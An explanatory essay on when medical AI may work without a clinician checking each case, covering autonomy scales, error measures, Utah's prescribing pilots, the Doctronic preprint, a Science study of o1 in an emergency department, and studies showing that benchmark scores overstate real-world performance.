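# When medical AI may work unsupervised: what is needed beyond evaluation results

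## What it means for medical AI to work unsupervised

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of clinical work, such as grading photographs of the retina, summarising a patient's records, answering health questions or calculating a drug dose. In most of these uses, a licensed clinician sees the output and decides what to do. In a smaller group, the output is the decision, and no clinician looks at the case before a patient gets a negative screening result or a pharmacy gets a prescription. Companies and regulators usually call such systems autonomous, but "unsupervised" is more exact because they differ from other medical AI in that no person checks their output.

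The case for removing the clinician rests largely on shortage and delay. In MedCity News' *We’re Close to Clinical AI with No Human in the Loop*, Paul Testa, chief health informatics officer at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, blamed low rates of screening for diabetic eye disease (around 15% nationally) on the manual steps of ordering, interpreting and referring. He argued that patients with high blood pressure can take six to nine months to reach their target because each small change of dose needs another contact with the health system. These are good reasons to want automation, but they don't show that any given system is safe enough. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), thinks AI that practises medicine alone should meet the same high standards as humans and doubts that it can, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without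 A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Developers usually answer such doubts by citing consistent results from large evaluations, and much of the dispute is about how much can be concluded from those results.

### The defining question

Medical AI works unsupervised when its decision takes effect without a clinician checking that case first. A decision takes effect when it changes what happens to the patient, such as when a result goes out, a prescription reaches the pharmacy, or the patient is told to inject a different dose.

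AI that advises clinicians is therefore supervised, no matter how good its advice is or how rarely they overrule it. A clinician may be tired or trust the AI too much, but still has a chance to stop an error before it reaches the patient.

Medical AI still works unsupervised if physicians only review a sample of its cases afterwards. Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams in Utah, has agreed to a schedule that begins with supervised use and then moves to unsupervised use. HealthDay reported that a physician reviews the prescriptions of the first 100 patients before release, reviews those of the next 400 weekly after release, and then spot-checks at least 10% each month. Supervision therefore ends after patient 100, although the software stays the same. The weekly review may well protect patient 300 by exposing a pattern of mistakes, but it comes too late to stop patient 101's prescription.

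A physician's name on the order does not settle the matter either. The state office that runs Utah's pilots explains in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* that a licensed physician approves every refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". A physician who approves a protocol has checked a rule. Nobody has yet checked whether the rule suits this patient. (A pharmacist may still query the prescription, which is a real safeguard, though pharmacists do not normally repeat the assessment that led to it.)

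General chatbots fall outside the definition for another reason: they inform patients but do not order anything. The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* cites a finding by the health research group KFF that a third of Americans now turn to chatbots for medical guidance. Some of that guidance surely changes what people do, and a falsely reassured person may stay at home with a serious illness. The distinction is narrow, because a dosing app also shows patients text, but the app's instructions are part of the patient's treatment. A regulator has cleared the app for that purpose, and the patient is supposed to follow what it says.

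A single test is useful partly because terms such as "agentic" and "autonomous" are used loosely. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States about "agentic" AI, meaning software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. They found that the term had no shared definition and that products sold as autonomous worked under near-total human oversight. The Spokesman-Review reported that neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor any state licensing board allows a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine. This is compatible with the unsupervised systems now in use, because each does one narrow task and a licence to practise medicine is broad.

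### Systems in or near unsupervised use

Unsupervised AI has the longest record in retinal screening. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the images. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* lists automated retinal analysis as one of only two machine-learning services that had a full US billing code at the time of publication. The Lithuanian company Oxipit has held a CE mark, the European conformity marking for medical devices, since 2022 for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The British company Skin Analytics obtained a CE mark in 2025 for software that can rule out cancer in a photographed skin lesion without a dermatologist.

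Prescribing is at an earlier stage. In Utah, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor originally wrote, but a physician still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, according to the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, October 2026). Nolla's acne app, which can start a treatment as well as continue one, opened to Utah patients on 5 October 2026 under the review schedule above.

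Some apps already adjust insulin doses without a physician checking each one. UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, computes insulin instructions within limits that a physician sets once. FDA (2025) cleared it in December, and UpDoc (2026) announced first deployments at four health systems the following June. *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026), a company announcement from DreaMed Diabetes, describes a newer app that sends dose recommendations straight to patients, with no provider configuring the starting point or approving each change.

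### Two scales of autonomy, and where they disagree

Several groups have tried to define levels of autonomy. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the medical uses of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, into four levels by what the system may do. At L0 it explains general facts, such as what an MRI scan is. At L1 it reorganises information, for instance by extracting the medication list from a discharge note. At L2 it makes a recommendation about a particular patient, such as whether an MRI is appropriate, but takes no action. At L3 it can use other software, but only to draft actions for approval. For example, it can gather earlier results, prepare an MRI order and queue it for a clinician's signature.

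The scale is meant to match tests to permissions. An L0 tool needs tests of factual accuracy. An L2 tool also needs tests of calibration, or whether its confidence tracks how often it is right. L3 introduces a new kind of error, in which a system reasons correctly but sends a malformed order to the records software. Each level also has the unsolved problems of the levels below it. The scale ends at L3, where a clinician still signs off, so it does not cover any unsupervised clinical decision-making. Ye and colleagues expect later systems to carry out some pre-approved, low-risk steps without a signature each time, but they do not assign those systems a level.

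The second scale comes from billing. US clinicians report their services with Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, which the AMA publishes. *CPT Appendix S* sorts software into three classes by its output and the role of that output in care. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data, without a score or a conclusion, for a physician to interpret. Augmentative software produces a new measurement, score or category that contributes to managing the patient. Autonomous software produces its own clinical interpretation without a physician taking part at the time. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that 43 codes use these classes.

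The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must implement or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the software gives a reasonable opportunity to cancel before it acts, for example through an alert. At Level III, the software acts and continues unless a physician intervenes.

So a billing code may call software "autonomous" even when a doctor must act on each recommendation before it takes effect. In the AMA's definitions, "automatically" covers only the step from input to output, not what happens to the patient afterwards. The following comparison applies both sets of definitions to four hypothetical systems.

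| What the system does | Ye and colleagues | AMA | Does a clinician check first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises a doctor that a patient needs a particular scan | L2 | Autonomous, Level I | Yes |
| Drafts the order and queues it for signature | L3 | Autonomous, Level I | Yes |
| Sends the order unless a doctor cancels it after an alert | No level | Autonomous, Level II | Only if someone reads the alert in time |
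| Adjusts treatment until a doctor intervenes | No level | Autonomous, Level III | No |

The third row is hard to classify because an opportunity to object counts as a check only if a named person is looking, and a definition of the software cannot guarantee that. The May 2026 revision tightened Level III. Under the earlier wording, in AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, a physician only had to take the initiative to contest the software's action. The current text calls for oversight and review of performance, typically over several interventions, but this review still happens after the event. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a policy blog, objects more broadly that the three classes mix several axes of classification. This seems right, because how complex an output is and who acts on it are separate matters, and only the second determines whether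 a use is unsupervised.

### Intended use and the measurement of errors

Any claim about how well a system performs needs an intended use, which is the developer's statement of the task, patients, setting and user the system is meant for. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc gives a typical example. The patients are people aged 18 or over diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, and the document excludes those with type 1. The app is available only on prescription, for use at home and in healthcare settings. A trained healthcare provider enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the adjustment algorithm, and the software computes instructions from those settings. Good results under these conditions do not show that the app would perform as well for patients under 18, or in a clinic where nobody is trained to enter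 the settings.

Scoring also requires a reference standard, the answer that evaluators treat as correct. For a retinal photograph, this might be the majority verdict of several specialists. Suppose a system screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have eye disease by the reference standard.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| System refers the patient | 90 | 90 |
| System clears the patient | 10 | 810 |

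In a group of 1,000 people, 100 have the disease and 900 do not. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the system correctly clears, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Overall accuracy is 90% too, but this single number is a poor basis for trusting a screening tool, because a system that cleared all 1,000 people would also be 90% accurate, with a sensitivity of zero.

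The two kinds of error have different consequences when no clinician reviews the images. The 90 healthy people who are referred lose time and may worry, but a specialist then sees them. The 10 people whom the system wrongly clears go home without anyone having looked at their images. The number of missed cases also depends on how common the disease is among the people screened. If only 10 people in 1,000 had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give one missed case and 108 referrals, of which 9 would be correct.

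Many clinical decisions have no reference standard when they are made. It may take months to learn whether renewing a prescription was wise, if it ever becomes clear, so evaluators often use concordance, the rate at which the system's decisions match a clinician's. Nolla, for example, must report to Utah how often its decisions agree with those of the reviewing physicians (Cybernews, *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*). Concordance is informative, but a system can match a clinician's decisions by repeating the clinician's mistakes. A system that perfectly copied a doctor who misses 20 of every 100 sick patients would have a concordance of 100% and a sensitivity of 80%.

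### The ladder of evaluation

"Evaluation" can mean anything from a multiple-choice exam to years of follow-up, so readers can't tell from the word alone how closely a test resembled real care.

Question sets are the cheapest tests. MedQA draws its questions from US medical licensing exams, while HealthBench grades whole conversations against criteria written by physicians. Ye and colleagues regard exam questions as low-cost checks of factual breadth, suited to tools at L0 and L1. They are quick to compare and easy to repeat, but the question writer has already selected the relevant facts. Simulated clinics such as AgentClinic partly address this by requiring the AI to gather information and use tools over a whole encounter, though the patients are still invented.

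Retrospective evaluation runs the system on stored records of real patients. The cases are as messy as those in ordinary practice, and the later course of the illness may be a better reference standard than any panel of experts. But the system cannot ask a patient a question the original doctor never asked, or see the result of a test nobody ordered.

In silent running, also known as shadow deployment, the system receives live cases alongside normal care, but staff do not see or act on its output. Developers can learn whether data arrive late or records are incomplete, and how often the system would have declined to decide. Because no one acts on the output, patients face no risk from its mistakes, but developers cannot learn what patients and staff would do with its decisions.

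That takes a prospective trial, in which researchers enrol patients, let the system's decisions affect their care, and follow them from then on. Ideally, the researchers randomly assign patients to the system or to a comparator such as usual care. Such evidence is scarce. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research showing that most AI-related clinical trials take place at a single centre with a small population, and that many AI devices reach the market by routes that require no prospective clinical evaluation. The research they cite also shows that recalls are concentrated among products without clinical validation.

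Surveillance continues after release, as patients, clinics and the software change, but it gets little attention beforehand. In a meta-analysis that Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite, 83% of evaluations of agentic AI examined technical correctness and 5% examined behaviour over time. Surveillance is also harder for an unsupervised system because there is no clinician checking each case, whose corrections would record possible errors. The developer has to find errors by sampling cases, inviting complaints or tracking patients' outcomes.

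## The argument from strong evaluation results to unsupervised use

A developer who cites good test results as grounds for unsupervised use is relying on more than the results. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The system has matched or beaten competent clinicians consistently, over many cases.
2. The test measured the task as the system will do it.
3. The test was large and varied enough to reveal serious harm.
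4. The results did not depend on a human who will be absent once the system works alone.
5. The deployed system is the one in the test, and it will stay so.

Therefore, unsupervised use is justified.

This is a strong argument. Someone who accepts all five premises can't object merely that AI makes mistakes, because clinicians make mistakes too, and on the first premise they make at least as many. Nor can they ask for a clinician to check every case as a routine precaution, unless they can name errors that the clinician would catch and the test had missed. (The conclusion also assumes that doing as well as a competent clinician is good enough. One could dispute that, but it is a reasonable standard and the main difficulties lie elsewhere.)

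The premises need different kinds of evidence, and a bigger evaluation of the same kind supplies little of it.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | Would more cases of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Matches or beats clinicians | A sound reference standard, a fair comparator, and graders who don't know whose answer they are reading | Partly. The estimate becomes more precise, but a poor reference standard stays poor |
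| 2. Measures the real task | Cases, information and outputs like those in the intended use | No |
| 3. Would have revealed serious harm | Many cases, including unusual and dangerous ones, and follow-up of the patients | Yes, if the new cases are varied and someone follows the patients |
| 4. No help from an absent human | A test without the human, or a record of what the human supplied and corrected | No |
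| 5. Same system in use | A frozen, identified version, rules for changing it, and monitoring after release | No |

Some researchers who build tests for medical AI are careful not to infer from good results that a system is ready for unsupervised use. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a test in which an AI has to question a simulated patient, states that it was not designed to support claims that a system is suitable for autonomous deployment. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of such tests, warns that a model with a good score on a static test may still fail when it has to use tools, keep track of long records or complete a consultation. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) reports that most studies of medical agents still rely on public datasets, old records, simulated clinics or limited expert evaluation.

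### The Doctronic preprint

Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah are a good test of the argument because the company supported its request with one study. Its application, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites the study's main results and concludes that Doctronic can achieve "comparable clinical decision-making to human providers". Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade publication, reported that the data convinced Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, two of the study's authors, that their system could renew prescriptions safely. The data also impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

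*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of 500 consecutive urgent-care encounters from the first week of March 2025. It is a preprint, posted without waiting for a journal's peer review. Each patient first had a text chat with Doctronic, which wrote a note containing at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the same patient by video and wrote a second note. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, compared the two notes, and a physician reviewed the pairs in which GPT-4 had found different leading diagnoses.

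The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of encounters, and their treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. The paper reports no hallucinations, which it defines as diagnoses or treatments without support in the patient's conversation. In the discordant cases, the reviewing physician preferred the AI's note 36.1% of the time and the clinician's 9.3%. All eight authors own equity in Doctronic, the company that makes the AI. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a good reason to look closely at how the authors produced them.

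The study had no independent reference standard. It measured concordance with the clinician's note, and nobody followed the patients to find out whether the AI or the clinician was right. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". Concordance can also underrate a good system. They cite an earlier study of a different urgent-care AI, developed by K Health, in which the AI and clinicians agreed in only 56.8% of visits, yet expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal more often than the clinicians' (77.1% against 67.1%).

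A more serious problem is that the clinicians received the AI's note before they met the patient. The authors acknowledge that this may have drawn clinicians towards the AI's view (anchoring). In one published example, the clinician of a patient with a sore throat wrote "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient" under "Plan", and added little more than that the patient had agreed. "Intake" appears to mean the AI's note. GPT-4 counted the two plans as aligned, even though the clinician's plan was at least partly a reference to the AI's.

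More encounters would not have fixed this. Suppose clinicians working independently would have reached Doctronic's leading diagnosis in 70% of cases, and reading its note first raised the figure to 81%. With 500 encounters, the margin of error around 81% is about 3.5 percentage points either way. With 50,000, it would shrink to about a third of a point, but the estimate would still be close to 81% rather than 70%. Ten more studies with the same design would probably agree with one another, so consistency between evaluations is weak evidence when they share a flaw.

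The 99.2% figure also depends on which plans GPT-4 classified as aligned. In the sore-throat case, the AI proposed a strep test, with antibiotics only if the test was positive, while the clinician decided to treat for strep straight away. GPT-4 classified these plans as aligned. In another case, a man had increasing trouble swallowing solid food, and both plans included an endoscopy (a camera examination of the gullet). GPT-4 classified those plans as not aligned. It also scored the similarity of the two notes' clinical impressions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant nearly identical, and its scores averaged 6.1. Doctronic's web page *Prescription refills* now tells patients that clinicians "agreed with Doctronic's treatment plans in 99.2% of cases", but the figure comes from a language model's comparison of the AI's and clinicians' notes.

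The comparison in which the AI came out ahead is smaller than it sounds. It covers 97 encounters:

| Reviewing physician's verdict | Encounters |
|---|---|
| AI's note better | 35 |
| Clinician's note better | 9 |
| Same diagnosis after all, in different words | 36 |
| Could not tell | 17 |

The AI's 35 wins are therefore 7% of the 500 encounters. One physician made these judgements and could recognise the AI's notes by their style, so this part of the study was not blinded. (The reported 405 matches and 97 mismatches also add up to 502, not 500.) The AI had four times as many wins as losses, which is still encouraging. But the paper reports this kind of review only for mismatches, so if the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis and the clinician accepted it, the study counted that as a success.

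The absence of hallucinations is good news, but a note can be faithful to the conversation and still lack a fact that the AI never obtained. In the sore-throat case, the clinician recorded that the patient's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, which the AI's note didn't mention. In a case of oral thrush, the clinician recorded that the patient had taken the antibiotic Flagyl the week before, while the AI's note listed no recent changes in medication. These omissions would not necessarily have led to bad care, because the AI had proposed a strep test in the first case and ranked thrush first in the second. But in both cases a clinician supplied the missing fact, and an unsupervised system would not have that help.

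The preprint gives some support to the first of the five premises, for common urgent complaints, though anchoring makes it hard to say how much. It does little to support the second, because the researchers tested diagnosis in urgent care, where sinusitis and influenza were the most common conditions, and Doctronic wanted to renew long-term prescriptions. Someone who renews a blood thinner needs to know about kidney function and new medicines, and the study did not test prescription renewal. The study also provides little evidence about serious harm, since GPT-4 rated only 3% of encounters highly complex, and the researchers calculated that finding no hallucinations in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.7%. It can't support the fourth premise at all, because a clinician saw every patient. As for the fifth, Doctronic promised in its application to feed clinical outcomes back into the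 AI's training, so it intended the system to change.

Doctronic proposed starting under supervision, with physicians approving the renewals of the first 250 patients before release. The preprint is reasonable evidence for starting a trial of that kind. But Hayat and colleagues also conclude that the system can assess urgent-care patients "autonomously and safely", although their study never let it assess patients autonomously.

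### A stronger result from an emergency department

The best independent evidence for the first premise is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026), which compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. None of its authors lists OpenAI as an employer, although one works for Microsoft and another is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind.

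Five of the experiments used written cases. In one, physicians and the model decided how to manage five patients, and graders scored the answers with a rubric developed with 25 experts. The model's median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians who could use conventional resources such as internet search. In another, graders gave the model full marks for its written reasoning 78 times out of 80, and senior physicians 28 times out of 80. The model's advantage was less clear elsewhere. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, which it could not have memorised, it scored about 20 points higher than physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was also not significantly better at listing the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the ones most dangerous to overlook. This last result probably matters more for unsupervised use than the full marks for reasoning.

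The sixth experiment used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each patient's stay, the model and two senior physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the same text. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The blinding worked well. When asked to guess the source, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The table gives the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

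| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is a much better test than Doctronic's. The records were real, the physicians had not seen the model's answers, and the graders compared each list with a final diagnosis based on the whole medical record, including follow-up visits. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world". The first premise looks well supported for this task.

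It is less clear that the model could work without clinicians. An earlier preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about the text the model read. The triage text included a nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis. The text from later stages included the emergency physician's examination and reasoning, followed by the admitting team's own assessment and plan. The comparison was fair because the two physicians read the same material, but a hospital that removed its clinicians would also lose the examinations and notes the model relied on.

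The researchers also sampled only admitted patients, so the results do not show how the model would do with the many patients who go home from an emergency department. Sending home someone who is seriously ill is among the worst mistakes an unsupervised system could make there, and this sample could not reveal it. At triage, the model's list lacked the right diagnosis in 25 of the 76 cases. The physicians did worse. A second opinion can be valuable even if it is often wrong, because the treating doctor can ignore it, but a decision that takes effect without a doctor's review has to meet a higher standard.

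Brodeur and colleagues do not propose that the model decide alone. They describe the emergency experiment as "a proof of concept" and point out that emergency decisions often concern how urgently patients need care, where they should go and what to do for them immediately, rather than the exact diagnosis. They also note that the model worked only with text, while clinicians can see and hear that a patient is in distress. What they ask for is prospective trials, along with studies of how clinicians and AI work together. (The word "superhuman", prominent in the preprint, does not appear in the published abstract or conclusions.)

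o1 is an old model, and its successors would probably do better, as the paper also expects. Better models strengthen the first premise and may reduce the number of serious errors a test has to look for. But the sample would still exclude discharged patients, and the results would still not show what happens when nobody writes the nurse's note.

### The cost of waiting

The most persuasive reason to act on incomplete evidence is that patients are already coming to harm without AI. Doctronic makes this argument in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*. In its application, the company reports that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and that some have no providers. People who cannot renew a prescription may stop taking a medicine that works, such as blood-pressure tablets, and a regulator's caution does not make them safer.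 The company puts the cost of patients not taking their medicines at between $100 billion and $300 billion a year in direct US healthcare spending.

The AI should also be compared with ordinary clinical practice, not with an ideal doctor. According to the application, clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical contact with the patient. In considering whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the benefits of access against the information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. If a busy doctor ordinarily renews a prescription with a quick click, an AI that asks about side effects and interactions every time could plausibly be safer. A JAMA essay described in Medical Economics goes further, suggesting that AI alone may come to outperform physicians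 who use it.

The argument from lack of access is weaker when patients have other options. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lets the AI renew prescriptions for Utah residents, including those with a doctor nearby. The same application advertises a network of more than 100 physicians in Utah who see patients by video for $39. For many users, the realistic alternative to the AI is therefore a fairly cheap video visit rather than no care, though the visit still takes a physician's time.

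For patients who have no alternative, the argument is much stronger and no longer requires the AI to match a clinician, because a system that is worse than a clinician may still be better than nothing. That still has to be shown, and neither study tried to show it. Every patient in the Doctronic study saw a clinician, and every patient in the Boston study was in hospital. The answer may also vary by drug. Doctronic's list of permitted medicines runs from vitamin D to apixaban, which prevents blood clots. A gap in treatment with apixaban can lead to a stroke, but continuing it in someone who has started to bleed can be fatal. Patients without a doctor are harmed most by a gap, but they also have nobody to notice a wrong renewal.

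### What a medical licence presupposes

Advocates of unsupervised AI can also point out that states do not license clinicians on the basis of outcome trials. A new doctor starts work after passing her exams and completing her training, without having to prove in a randomised trial that her patients live longer than her colleagues' patients. Advocates can argue that software should not have to do more.

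The objection is right about trials, but passing exams does not entitle a doctor to work alone either. Hayat and colleagues report that medical training takes 11 to 15 years. Physicians spend much of that time treating real patients while senior doctors check their work. A benchmark or a study of old records is closer to the exams. The equivalent of the supervised years would be a period in which the AI does its actual job with its actual patients and a clinician checks each decision before it takes effect.

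Passing an exam is also stronger evidence about a person than about software. Examiners can test only a few abilities, and they infer the rest from long experience of what people who pass are like. Someone who can explain a difficult drug interaction will almost certainly notice that a patient is confused or holding someone else's pill bottle. We have no comparable experience with AI, whose abilities can be very uneven. In the Science study, the same model got nearly perfect marks for its reasoning but had no clear advantage on the diagnoses that are most dangerous to miss.

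The comparison favours AI on scope. A medical licence is broad in law, although in practice doctors keep to a specialty and learn when to refer. An AI's scope can be far narrower. The Utah Department of Commerce explains in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic may not handle controlled substances or start or change a treatment, and must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. A narrow task requires less evidence than general practice, provided the evidence is about that task.

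Licensing also makes an identifiable person answerable. A doctor who renews prescriptions carelessly can lose her licence, so she has a strong reason to be careful even when nobody is watching. Utah's agreement with Doctronic suspends part of this accountability. The state promises not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against the AI's renewals, or its rules on professional conduct against a clinician whose only role is as the named prescriber. Injured patients keep their legal remedies. In a joint letter to the chair of the state's medical board, the American College of Physicians said that clinical decisions must stay grounded in "professional medical judgment and accountability".

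In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, arguing that each refill requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions. That is how renewals ought to work, but if Doctronic is right about rushed doctors, many don't work that way. The state refused, replying that the programme was already operating safely because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision. It did not rely on the point about rushed doctors or on the preprint. Its reply is a good defence of the supervised phase, but it doesn't apply to the later phases, in which the AI's prescriptions would go out before any physician had looked at them.

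## Whether an evaluation measures the work the system will do

The developer's second premise is that the test measured the task as the system will do it. A test is valid for a purpose if its results support the conclusion drawn from them. A written driving exam is a valid test of whether someone knows the road signs but a poor test of whether they can park. A test of a clinical system has to match the intended use in four respects: the inputs the system receives, the user who supplies them and reads the answer, the action the system takes, and the outcome evaluators use to judge it.

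Suppose a company wants its AI to renew blood-pressure tablets by text chat, and cites a score of 96% on medical exam questions as evidence that it can. The AI could earn that score and still fail in practice, because the exam differs from the job in four ways. Exam questions state the patient's kidney function, which a patient in the chat may not know. Doctors write the questions and include the relevant details, but a patient may not think to mention the ibuprofen he takes for his knee. A correct exam answer only names a drug, while the job includes ordering a blood test and noticing if the result never comes back. Finally, examiners mark answers against a key, which doesn't show whether the AI's care would help patients avoid strokes.

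Very high scores on medical exams are now normal. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models, including GPT-5, on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam, and all four scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. Models have little room left to improve on exams of this kind, but their performance can fall by tens of percentage points when the work they do differs from the test.

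### Exam questions with the right answer removed

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option (in one question, "Reassurance") with "None of the other answers". They kept the clinical problems the same. A clinician checked that the new option was correct, which left 68 questions. Six models answered both versions of these questions, with a prompt that encouraged them to reason step by step.

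All six models did worse on the altered questions, by between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 dropped the least, from 63 correct answers to 57, and Llama 3.3 dropped the most, from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned its way to the original answer should have coped with the change, so they take the drop as a sign that the models rely partly on matching familiar patterns.

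That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A model has to rule out every alternative to choose "None of the other answers", which is harder than recognising one good answer. Also, no doctors took the altered test for comparison. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* did compare models with physicians, using scenarios in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. The models, which included OpenAI's o1, did worse than the physicians and were overconfident.

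The reason the scores fell hardly matters for the second premise. Llama's original 81% measured only its performance on questions that listed the right answer, and its score dropped to 43% when they didn't. The two models that lost least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the two built to reason before answering, and newer models would probably lose even less. But patients do not arrive with a list of options. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), a summary of a Stanford-Harvard review, reports that performance also fell when models had to ask follow-up questions or revise a decision as new details emerged. It cites an analysis of more than 500 studies of medical AI, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

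### When members of the public supply the information

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when the person using the model has no medical training. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to work through scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, in the control group, with whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

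The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models and ran a version in which a language model played the patient. The table shows averages across the three models.

| Who worked through the scenario | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient, advised by a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
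| Real person, advised by a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used AI were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the full scenario. One reason is that participants left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of what the model needed. Even when a model suggested the right condition, participants often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the AI told one to seek emergency care and the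 other to lie down in a dark room.

Nobody in this experiment was ill. Participants received £2.25 to imagine symptoms from a written description, and someone with a real headache can answer questions the description doesn't cover. The models also date from 2024. So the 34.5% figure is a poor estimate of how patients would do with current AI. The comparison between the rows is more useful, because the same models and scenarios gave very different results depending on who entered the prompts.

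An unsupervised prescribing system would avoid some of this trouble because it would make the decision itself instead of offering the patient two or three possibilities to choose from. But it would still depend on what the patient tells it, and it would have to ask for whatever the patient leaves out. A test that gives the model the complete case at the start cannot measure how well it asks for missing information.

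Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. They scored each model on MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while the participants' success rate was below 20%. Simulated patients were not much better predictors. Across scenarios, their success in choosing the right course of action was only weakly related to that of real people, and their success in naming conditions showed no relationship.

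### From naming a disease to managing it

The first row of the table also shows that when the models received every fact directly, without a confused user in between, they named a relevant condition almost every time but chose the right course of action only slightly more than half the time. Diagnosis is the easiest part of clinical work to score, and many evaluations measure only that. A clinician also has to take the history, order tests, choose and adjust treatment, and check later whether it worked.

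Bian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure more of this work in *RESPClinBench*, using 623 cases adapted from real respiratory records. Physicians broke each reference answer into specific actions, such as reviewing a medicine or arranging monitoring. Each response from the seven models was scored separately on the share of those actions it included and on its overall quality, which an AI judge graded with a rubric (a list of marking criteria).

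In 427 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition, the quality score averaged 32 points higher than the share of required actions included, and the two scores were barely correlated (0.09). In 196 cases of lung nodules, the gap was 19 points. The models scored highest on clarity. In the COPD cases, they scored lowest on care that doesn't involve drugs, such as rehabilitation and vaccination. A missing action isn't always a mistake, since a good doctor might leave some for the next visit, but a 32-point gap is hard to explain that way.

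Systems with similar overall scores can also pose different safety risks. On the chronic lung cases, Qwen3.5 scored 69 and GPT-5.4 scored 68, but the AI judge flagged a medication-safety risk in 17% of Qwen3.5's responses and 40% of GPT-5.4's. A hospital that compared only the overall scores might reasonably have treated the two systems as equal.

Scores can vary just as widely between tasks within a single specialty. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used 2,263 items from heart care, and the average score across seven models ranged from 86 for organising test reports to 17 for reading electrocardiograms. The best model's overall average of about 63 would not help someone judge its performance on either task. For emergency treatment, the models scored 52 points higher for quality than for coverage of the key points.

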